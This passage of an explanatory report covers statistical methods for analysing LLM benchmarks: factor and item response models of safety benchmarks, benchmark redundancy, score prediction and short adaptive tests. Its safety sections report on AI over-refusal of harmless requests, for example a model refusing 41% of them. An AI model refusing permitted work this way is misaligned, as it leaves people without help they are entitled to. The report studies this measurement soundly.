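| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard, in the opposite direction (answering harmless ones) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions); Do-Not-Answer (refusing harmful requests) | Similarity to reference answers; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (refusing harmful requests); Health-ORSC (contextual harm) | Matching set phrases |

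Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. Four benchmarks load on it, one of them negatively, as a trade-off between strictness and over-refusal would produce. The other two factors have only two benchmarks each, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.58. Each pair includes a benchmark of harmful requests that would be expected to load on refusal strictness.

Differences in marking could also explain the three factors, which match the three groups of methods in the marking column exactly. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks marked by matching set phrases, so a model that refuses in unusual words could lose marks on both. "Contextual harm" might therefore partly measure how a model words its refusals. Differences in marking would not explain why scores on OR-Bench-Hard move in the opposite direction to scores on the other refusal benchmarks, so they cast less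 doubt on the first factor.

As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to the 5,055 items that still varied among those 134 models. The item response model with two abilities had the best BIC. The log-likelihood of held-out models' answers rose by 14,718 with a second ability, by 6,794 with a third and by 2,286 with a fourth. This supports their view that there are at least two abilities and probably a third.

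The factors also affect how to combine the scores. The abilities on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18, so averaging them cancels much of what they share. If the OR-Bench-Hard abilities are reversed, the correlation rises to 0.78 and the average of the three abilities consistently measures strictness. But that average is a poor target for developers, since a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests.

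A fitted item response model can also flag unusual behaviour in a single AI system, because it assigns a low probability to failing easy items while passing hard ones.

### Where the two studies overlap

HarmBench is the only benchmark in both studies. In each, it is close to the centre of the main safety-related axis, which Ai2 named "safety" and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named "refusal strictness". The names imply different predictions, because a safe model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, while a strict model should tend to refuse both.

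OR-Bench-Hard supports the second name, since models' abilities on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The evidence in BenchMIRT is less clear. Harmless prompts in WildJailbreak aligned with the reasoning axis, and XSTest, which is half harmless prompts, correlated moderately with both axes. The results may differ because OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless requests chosen to look especially dangerous, which a strict model is more likely to refuse.

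*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. This excludes the −0.7 in the larger study, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It is more likely that several of the 21 models complied with harmful requests so rarely that there was little variation to correlate. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Strictness is therefore a tendency across some groups of models, but it doesn't reliably predict how a single model behaves.

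The two studies also could not have found the same set of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no ordinary capability benchmarks, so a capability factor in their data would have to be labelled as something else. "Truthfulness" is a candidate, because TruthfulQA correlated at 0.81 with capability in the 2024 study. But that study used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while the newer study marked written answers, so the correlation may not hold there.

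### Mapping unexpected successes

Multidimensional models assume that more of an ability never hurts, if the discriminations are positive. Some differences between models don't fit this pattern, such as a habit of answering "yes". Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a latent space item response model, which places models and items on one map:

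P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + β − distance)))

Here θ is the model's overall level, β is the item's easiness, and the distance is measured between the model and the item on the map. If θ + β is 1.5, the model has a 73% chance on an item at a distance of 0.5 and a 27% chance on an item at a distance of 2.5. The model therefore does better on nearby items than its overall level suggests. Rotating the map leaves all distances unchanged, so the analyst doesn't have to name the axes, but still has to work out why certain items lie close together.

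In a map of 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items, the items in several tasks split according to their correct answer. One of these tasks is Web of Lies, which asks whether a person is telling the truth. BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model apparently gave the same answer every time, so their similar scores of 49% and 51% are not evidence of similar reasoning ability.

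Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gains or loses from such tendencies. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Leaving the estimated answer tendencies out of the scores dropped the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and raised the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate than the original. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues tested 17 models on four benchmarks and scored them in two ways, by the option letter each model preferred and by the option text it preferred. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. Removing the letter tendencies from the letter-based ranking lowered the correlation to 0.88. An estimated tendency can include real differences in skill, because items with different answer letters may also differ in content.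 The map is most useful for finding items to inspect.

### Testing a factor's name

The software returns numbers, and the analyst chooses a name by looking at which items or benchmarks have the largest ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they "eyeballed carefully" the pattern behind their three names and that the names need more validation. A name is a hypothesis about results beyond the data that suggested it. "Truthfulness", for example, implies that a model with a high score will also be truthful on other tests.

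Kearns sets out the two classic requirements for a valid measure in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with measures of other abilities. This comparison is most informative when measures of the same ability use different formats and measures of different abilities share a format, because a shared format can by itself make scores correlate.

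Several of the doubtful names above could face tests of this kind:

- **Contextual harm.** Mark the existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers again with a language model. If AdvBench then joins the refusal benchmarks, the factor was largely a product of phrase matching.
- **Truthfulness.** Correlate models' positions on this factor with an independent capability measure, such as the ECI. A correlation near 1 would mean that the factor has the wrong name.
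- **General reasoning.** Give models BBQ's questions without the answer options. If the correlation with reasoning collapses, the original figure owed a lot to the format.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) runs both exploratory and confirmatory tests on HarmBench. The exploratory test fits up to ten unnamed abilities to the answers of 81 models on 398 items. The confirmatory test fits one factor each for standard, contextual and copyright requests. The estimated correlations between those three factors would show whether copyright requests measure something else, as BenchMIRT suggests.

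Experiments give stronger evidence than correlations. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, as we would expect if HarmBench measures strictness. If it does, the same instruction should also lower scores on OR-Bench-Hard, whereas scores on a measure of good judgement about harm should not fall in this way.

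Philosophers disagree about what justifies naming a benchmark after an ability. The causal view, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability exist in the test-taker and cause the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far found internal mechanisms mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 approach, which defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. Researchers would write down these relations before building a benchmark, then check whether the scores fit them.

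For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, which relates reasoning to working memory, processing speed and other capacities. This keeps the word close to its ordinary meaning, which matters because people who read that a model "reasons" will expect what they would expect of a person. But abilities may be related differently in models. If a reasoning benchmark failed to correlate with a memory benchmark, the benchmark could be flawed or the theory might not apply to models, and finding out which would require further tests with other measures of both abilities.

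## Finding benchmarks that repeat one another

Benchmarks cost money to run, and an average that includes two tests of the same ability counts that ability twice. With only a score matrix, analysts can look for overlap by comparing benchmarks in pairs, measuring the overlap in a whole set, or trying to predict missing scores from known ones.

### Rank correlations between pairs

Spearman's rank correlation compares models' positions on two benchmarks instead of their scores. For *n* models without ties, it is

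ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two positions. Ranks are useful here because a gain from 50% to 60% on one benchmark may go with a gain from 96% to 98% on another. An ordinary correlation treats that curved relationship as partial disagreement.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 15 benchmarks, with at least five models scored on both benchmarks in every pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark's subject is therefore only a weak guide to which others it duplicates.

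Two benchmarks tend to correlate more when the models tested span many years. Suppose three models from 2020 and three from 2026 take two benchmarks. Every newer model beats every older one on both, but within each generation the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders. The models' ranks on the two benchmarks differ by 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / 210 = 0.54. Epoch AI warns that this effect helps to explain the high correlations of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Someone choosing between current models should calculate the correlation among current models only.

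Five shared models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of the 132 benchmarks in their Microsoft matrix had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because the analysis included pairs with as few as five shared models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks correlate that strongly about 7% of the time. If a benchmark had 30 independent candidates, each sharing only five models with it, the probability of at least one chance match would be nearly 90%.

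In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) had much better coverage. They collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the visual and spatial skills a robot would need, and ran 159 missing tests themselves. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, but two pairs were much higher. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, whose questions are about the contents of a single image, correlated at 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, in which a model has to point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.860.

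When the researchers replaced each duplicate pair with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the ranking. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model built for robotics, fell nine places, and the general-purpose GPT-4o rose nine.

The audit also shows how to tell whether two benchmarks duplicate each other or just both depend on general capability. The researchers estimated general capability from nine other benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and a document-reading test, and removed its effect from scores on the 12 physical ones. The average correlation between the physical benchmarks fell to 0.250. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, fell from 0.729 to 0.197, so the two had agreed mainly because better models do better on both. The correlations within the two duplicate pairs stayed at about 0.8.

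A benchmark can also overlap with several others without closely matching any one of them. Navasardyan and Davtyan checked for this by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven, leaving out one model at a time. The R² ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA to 0.73 for Where2Place. These figures are probably a little high, because nine of the models are different sizes of InternVL3.5, and when one is left out, the other eight are still in the data.

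### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality summarises the overlap in a whole set of benchmarks as one number. If the λs are the eigenvalues from a principal components analysis, it is

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The three benchmarks that all correlated at 0.8 had eigenvalues of 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is 3, and their squares add up to 6.84, so the effective dimensionality is 3² / 6.84, or about 1.3. For three benchmarks, this value ranges from 1 if they are identical to 3 if they are unrelated.

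With standardised scores, the same number comes straight from the correlation table:

effective dimensionality = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average squared correlation)

Here *k* is the number of benchmarks. The example again gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.64) = 1.3. For the 12 physical-AI benchmarks, an average rank correlation of 0.487 implies a value of at most 3.3.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks and benchmark suites, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. The table shows some of the results.

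| Benchmark | Contents | Models | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Practical coding tasks | 153 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 134 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in 14 subjects | 47 | 6.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Six benchmark averages | 4,576 | 1.7 |
| BFCL | 20 categories of calls to software tools | 109 | 1.5 |

The leaderboard's six scores are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 equally important, unrelated scores. Two of its benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96.

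Sha and Zhao describe effective dimensionality as an upper bound because noise raises it. The random part of each right-or-wrong mark adds a little variance in its own direction, and together these variations look like many small abilities. Completely random answers from 134 coding agents on 500 tasks would give an effective dimensionality of about 106. The effect is large on MMLU-Pro, where the value falls from 6.8 to 1.1 when the items are first averaged into the 14 subjects. For BigCodeBench, only about eight components were larger than random data would produce. When Sha and Zhao split the models in half, one component clearly reappeared and a second did marginally.

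A table can measure more abilities than its effective dimensionality suggests. The earlier table of two mathematics and two coding benchmarks had exactly two factors, with eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, but its effective dimensionality is only 1.9. Because the eigenvalues are squared, the largest one has most of the influence, and a strong general factor can hide smaller abilities. Sha and Zhao also warn that the value may be too low for tables with six or fewer rows or columns, such as the leaderboard. The leaderboard's value of 1.7 means that most of the variation lies along one direction, but it doesn't rule out a useful third or fourth ability.

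The result also depends on which models are included. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of the leaderboard's models. When the researchers sorted the models by average score and took 500 at a time, it was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for fairly strong models and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. The correlation between MATH and MuSR even changed sign, from about 0.5 across all 4,576 models to −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known ones. So a benchmark that looks redundant in the full table may be the most informative one for choosing between particular models.

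Dropping a benchmark that overlaps with others can still change a ranking. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, but the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. When thousands of models have similar averages, small differences between two highly correlated benchmarks can reorder them.

### Predicting missing scores

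Matrix completion estimates the empty cells of a score matrix from the filled ones. It assumes the matrix has low rank, meaning a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark approximately reproduce every score. At rank 1, each score is a number for the model multiplied by a number for the benchmark. Rank 2 adds a second such product. A rank-2 approximation describes the 11,172 cells of the filtered Microsoft matrix with 434 numbers, plus row and column averages.

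Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this assumption on four blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. Two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance, but the blocks were small. The block with the most benchmarks had 13, but it covered only six models. Six models allow at most five components, and two of those five would explain about two thirds of the variance even in random data.

Larger tables can need more components. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) needed 2 components to explain 90% of the variance for the 57 subjects of MMLU, 6 for a set of text-embedding tasks and 8 for 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Smola calls a smaller version of the Microsoft matrix "estimation-limited" because too few models share scores to estimate its correlations well, so it may have more than two dimensions.

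BenchPress, the prediction method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, works as follows:

1. Convert each percentage *s* to log-odds, ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This turns 80%, 95% and 98% into 1.39, 2.94 and 3.89, which spreads out scores near the top. Scores that aren't percentages stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Make a first guess for each cell from the averages of its row and column.
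4. Approximate the remaining differences, r, by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. Start with random values. Hold the v's fixed and find the best u's, then hold the u's fixed and find the best v's, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
5. Reverse the first two steps to get percentages again.

Step 4 is called alternating least squares. Fitting the u's and v's together is hard because they multiply each other, but with one set fixed, finding the other is an ordinary regression. If there were only one factor, the best value for a model would be

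u = (sum of v × r) / (sum of v² + λ)

where the sums cover the benchmarks that the model has taken. Here λ is a small penalty, 0.1 in BenchPress, that stops u from becoming extreme when there are few scores.

Suppose a model has standardised scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two benchmarks whose v's are 1 and −0.5. Its average is 0.5, so its scores differ from the average by 0.4 and −0.4. Then u = (0.4 + 0.2) / (1.25 + 0.1) = 0.44. On a third benchmark with a v of 0.9, the predicted standardised score is 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.9. If that benchmark's log-odds have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the prediction is 75%. Using only the model's average, the prediction would be 67%.

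The researchers tested BenchPress in several ways.

| Known scores for the model being predicted | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Five benchmarks chosen from a low-cost list | 4.55 |
| Five random scores, with only older models in the data | 4.83 |

The five benchmarks chosen for accuracy were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and the Codeforces programming rating. When half of the scores were hidden, using each benchmark's average as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points, roughly twice that of BenchPress. The improvement was smaller on HELM's data, where BenchPress had an error of 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 when each benchmark's median was the prediction.

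All but the first of these errors make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error. In the last three tests, they also counted the known scores as predictions with zero error, which has a large effect when many scores are known. With ten known scores, the median error for newly released models fell to 2.57 points, and for Grok 3 Beta it was 0.5. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so ten of its errors were zero by definition, and the median was about equal to its smallest real error.

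### Comparing the errors with the gaps between models

An error of 4 or 5 points is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but often not compared with the gaps between leading models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, four leading models scored 80.3%, 69.2%, 58.6% and 54.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, so the gaps between successive scores are about 11, 11 and 4 points. Vellum, an AI software company, lists three Claude models within 1.4 points of one another on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

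The 90% prediction intervals in BenchPress average about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points on either side of the predicted score. Even Claude Fable 5's 11.1-point lead over the next model on SWE-Bench Pro is smaller than that 13.5-point margin for a single prediction.

BenchPress put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Many pairs combined a strong model with a weak one, and in some pairs only one of the two scores was a prediction. Picking out the best models was harder, and in a typical benchmark the predicted top tenth contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

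Predictions are also likely to be worse for a model that outperforms all earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods that estimate a benchmark's score from a few of its items, and found that the estimates were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit the methods. BenchPress solves a different problem, but it also relies on having similar models in its data.

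Some of the prediction error comes from the recorded scores. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic changed the harness. That change could not have been predicted from scores on other benchmarks.

The predictions are more useful for deciding what to run next. BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points. A developer comparing dozens of training runs could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks whose predictions are least reliable.

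### Why a predictable benchmark can still be useful

A predicted score describes what models with similar results usually get, so it can't show that a particular model is unusual. Suppose a model is predicted to score 60% on a mathematics benchmark but scores 85%. It may have seen the questions in training, or it may be unusually good at mathematics, but nobody would know to investigate without running the test. Similarly, if an update damages only a model's handling of long documents, the long-document score predicted from its other results will still look normal.

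Zeng and Papailiopoulos also argue that being able to infer a benchmark's score does not make the benchmark unnecessary. They add that results influence what developers choose to improve, so a correlation between two abilities could weaken if everyone stopped testing one of them.

Duplicates can also reduce noise. Each year's edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems in the usual evaluation set, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 8.9 points. Averaging two editions reduces this to 6.3 points. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos extended their low-cost list to ten benchmarks, it included two editions of AIME, which they attribute to this reduction in noise.

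A low correlation is just as ambiguous. If two benchmarks measure the same ability with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, they will correlate at √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67, and the noisier one will seem to add new information. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their least predictable benchmarks are distinctive or noisy, because that would require repeated runs with different prompts and random seeds.

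Outside evidence supports IFEval's independence from the other benchmarks. Removing it changed the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark did, and Hardy and colleagues found that instruction and chat training strongly raised the factor specific to IFEval.

### Dropping, keeping or down-weighting a benchmark

Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs of benchmarks that correlate above 0.9, and adding a new benchmark only if it correlates below 0.7 with every existing one. These are rules of thumb, and following the second would mean adding the noisy duplicate just described. It is safer to consider the benchmarks' reliability and purpose as well.

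| Highest correlation with another benchmark | Further evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Both benchmarks are long and reliable | Drop the more expensive or more saturated one from routine testing, but run it on major new models |
| Above 0.9 | Either benchmark is short | Keep both and average them into one column |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | They are meant to measure the same ability | Keep both and let them share one weight |
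| 0.7 to 0.9 | They are meant to measure different abilities | Keep both at full weight |
| Below 0.7 | Repeated runs agree | Keep at full weight |
| Below 0.7 | Repeated runs disagree | Lengthen or repair it, and give it little weight until then |

The correlation should be calculated from models in the ability range of interest, excluding near-copies of other models. Thirty independent models are a reasonable minimum. With thirty, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95, so two benchmarks whose correlation is close to a threshold could belong on either side of it. A test for a specific serious failure, such as giving dangerous medical advice, should be kept however strongly it correlates with other tests.

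Giving similar benchmarks less weight keeps them from dominating an average, but the right weights also depend on what the average is for. A robotics company that mainly needs models to point accurately might reasonably want pointing to count twice.

The best benchmark to keep from a group also depends on the purpose. Smola compared selection methods on 11 score matrices and found that choosing benchmarks that represent others well generally gave the best predictions. One such method takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark and chooses the selection that maximises the sum of these correlations. If the benchmarks include three near-identical chemistry tests and one test unlike any other, this method picks a chemistry test first because its scores predict those of the other two. Anyone who needs the unusual test's score will have to run that test, but its score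 is a poor basis for predicting the rest.

Navasardyan and Davtyan instead favour benchmarks that add something new. Starting from an empty set, they repeatedly add the benchmark with the highest value of

utility = g × (1 − R²)

where R² measures how well the benchmarks already chosen predict the candidate, and g, the Gini coefficient, measures how unequal its scores are. Four benchmarks captured 78.5% of the total utility of all 12. The rule passed over Where2Place three times after choosing its near-duplicate, RefSpatial-Bench, as intended. But noise also raises 1 − R², and g depends on the average score as well as the spread. RefSpatial-Bench was the first choice with a g of 0.34, mainly because its average was only 30%. If the researchers had recorded the share of wrong answers instead, its g would have been about 0.15, and SAT, a test of spatial reasoning about movement, would have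 come first. The standard deviation would avoid this problem.

Benchmarks need to be selected again as models improve. GPQA Diamond was the first choice in all four lists that Zeng and Papailiopoulos drew up for predicting scores. R&D World reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on it, and that Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it, so new releases may not have a score. The benchmark has only 198 questions, which gives a score at that level a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it can no longer separate leading models reliably.

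## Choosing the most informative items

An analyst who has a response matrix can shorten a benchmark instead of dropping it. Full runs can take a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, a 2025 study by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, cites 4,200 GPU hours for testing one large model on HELM. If earlier models' answers show which items separate strong models from weak ones, the analyst may need to test a new model on only a few dozen of those items.

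A small random subset of items can already estimate a model's full benchmark score fairly well. For a model that would score 60% on a benchmark with thousands of items, 100 random items give a score with a standard error of 4.9 points. Score calibration, which uses earlier models to learn how scores on those 100 items relate to full scores, can reduce this error without any careful choice of items. A study that reports a 97% cut in costs from using selected items hasn't shown that the selection helped, because the same number of random items would cut costs just as much. To show that, it would need to compare the selected items with a random subset of the same size, using the same score calibration.

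### Fixed short tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *metabench*, built one from the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from over 5,000 models on 28,632 items. The work has three steps:

1. **Calibrate the items.** Fit an item response model to the earlier models' answers. Kipnis and colleagues first removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items unrelated to the total score. They then cut each benchmark to 350 items by drawing 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that best predicted full scores.
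2. **Select items across the ability range.** Divide the range into bands and take the item with the most information in each band. Simply taking the most discriminating items could leave the test with nothing suitable for very weak or very strong models.
3. **Map back to the full score.** The selected items are not a representative sample, so the share that a model passes is a biased estimate of its full score. Fit a curve that predicts the full score from the estimated ability and the short score, then check it on models left out of the first two steps.

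The finished test has 858 items, just under 3% of the original items, with 93 to 237 from each benchmark. It reproduces scores on single benchmarks with a root-mean-square error of 1.24 points, and the average of all six with an error of 0.58 points.

The 1.24 figure overstates what the selection achieved, because it comes from predicting each benchmark with the short tests for all six. When Kipnis and colleagues used only a benchmark's own items, the error averaged 1.60 points. The best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size, with the same kind of regression, averaged 1.74, so selection reduced the error by about 8%. This is a demanding comparison because an ordinary random subset does worse than the best of 10,000. But it also shows that an analyst can get close to *metabench* by drawing many random subsets and keeping a good one.

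*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated scores on MMLU from 100 of its 14,000 items, with an average error under 2 points. One of its strategies groups items that the same models tend to pass, then takes a representative item from each group. Zhang and colleagues later compared its methods with others on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 items per model. The strongest *tinyBenchmarks* method had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 for a plain average of random items. But applying a regression to random items reduced the error to 2.9, so improving on the plain average didn't require choosing the items carefully.

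### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses items for each model as it goes along. It starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item with the most information at that estimate, updates it and repeats. The test stops after a set number of items or when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

Suppose the pool has five items, and the estimate starts at 0 with a standard normal prior. The table shows each unused item's information at the current estimate.

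| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | First choice (ability 0) | Second choice (ability 0.52) | Third choice (ability 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | **1.00** | Used | Used |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.80** | Used |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.55** |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Item 1 comes first, and the model passes it. With this prior, the new estimate is the ability at which

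θ = sum of a(x − P)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. At an ability of 0.52, the model has a 74% chance on item 1, and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52, so the two sides agree. Item 2 is now the most informative. Item 5's difficulty is closer to the estimate, but its discrimination is too low for it to be useful.

The model fails item 2, and the estimate falls to 0.31. It then passes item 3, and the estimate rises to 0.58. Over the three items, the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.63, then 0.57. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about eight more items, each as informative as item 1 was at the start.

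Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this procedure to follow six language models through training, testing dozens of saved versions of each. They calibrated the items on 102 other models. They also scored randomly chosen items both with and without an item response model, to separate the effect of choosing items from the effect of the scoring method.

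| Measure and number of items | Random items, plain average | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Ranking error, 100 items | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Ranking error, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 100 items | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

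Ranking error is the average distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark that measures the same ability. Fluctuation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by the net change, so a steady rise gives a value of about 1.

Compared with random items scored in the same way, adaptive items reduced the ranking error by 28% with ten items, 18% with 100 and 1% with 500. They reduced fluctuation by more, and that reduction was still 55% with 500 items. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to see whether a model is still improving from one saved version to the next.

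The number of items needed also varied during training. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping the evaluation once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, this took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

### Short safety tests

In their safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built both kinds of short test and compared them with random subsets matched for size, benchmark mix and score calibration. They repeatedly calibrated the items on 75% of the models and tested the results on the rest.

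Their fixed tests have 25 items for each of the three factors. Compared with randomly chosen items, they reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

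The researchers describe the ten-item tests as 97% to 99% cheaper than the full benchmarks. Adaptive selection itself saves less. For a combined score on all eight benchmarks, it roughly halved the number of items needed, with 25 adaptively selected items matching about 55 randomly sampled ones.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports savings of at least 80% from adaptive selection on benchmarks where a rank correlation above 0.9 was attainable, and up to 99.7% on AIR-Bench 2024. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026) approximated the ability estimates from the whole of HellaSwag using 41 items, with an average error of 0.157. These savings are also measured against full benchmarks, so they include whatever a random subset of items would have saved.

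### Models stronger than the calibration set

The most serious problem is that predictions are less accurate for new models that outperform all earlier ones. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues calibrated their methods on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table compares the results with those for randomly chosen models, again with 50 items.

| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
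|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Strongest *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions were among the best methods for models similar to those in the calibration data, but among the worst for stronger models. A regression fitted only to weak models captures how their answers on 50 items relate to their full scores, and that relation may not hold for a model that fails different items. The *tinyBenchmarks* method lost its advantage on stronger models, but its accuracy did not collapse. It uses an item response model, which can assign a new model an ability higher than any in the calibration data.

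Both *metabench* and the short safety tests use regression to predict the full score from the shorter test. In both cases, the test models were chosen at random, so the published errors apply to models similar to those in the calibration set and could be much larger for a new leading model.

AIPW was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It predicts the new model's result on every item from earlier models' results, then uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model passes 60% of the 50 sampled items, and the predictions average 64% for those items and 59% for the rest of a long benchmark. The sample was apparently 5 points too easy, so the estimate is about 55%. If the predictions are useless, the correction averages close to zero, and the estimate is roughly the plain average.

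Zhang and colleagues write that no method beat a plain average of twice as many random items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 items had 4.0. For similar models, however, a regression on 50 items had a smaller error (2.9 points) than 100 random items (3.3). Score calibration can therefore reduce error more than doubling the sample does, provided that the new model resembles the old ones.

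A related weakness of adaptive tests is that they can't rank items by difficulty if no calibration model passed them, because the data show only that these items are hard. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all the calibration models would quickly reach such items. They recommend refitting the item response model regularly with new results.

Refitting usually requires models that have answered most of the items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses the harder case in which few models have answered any of a task's items and those models have few items in common.

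### Gaming, rare failures and ageing items

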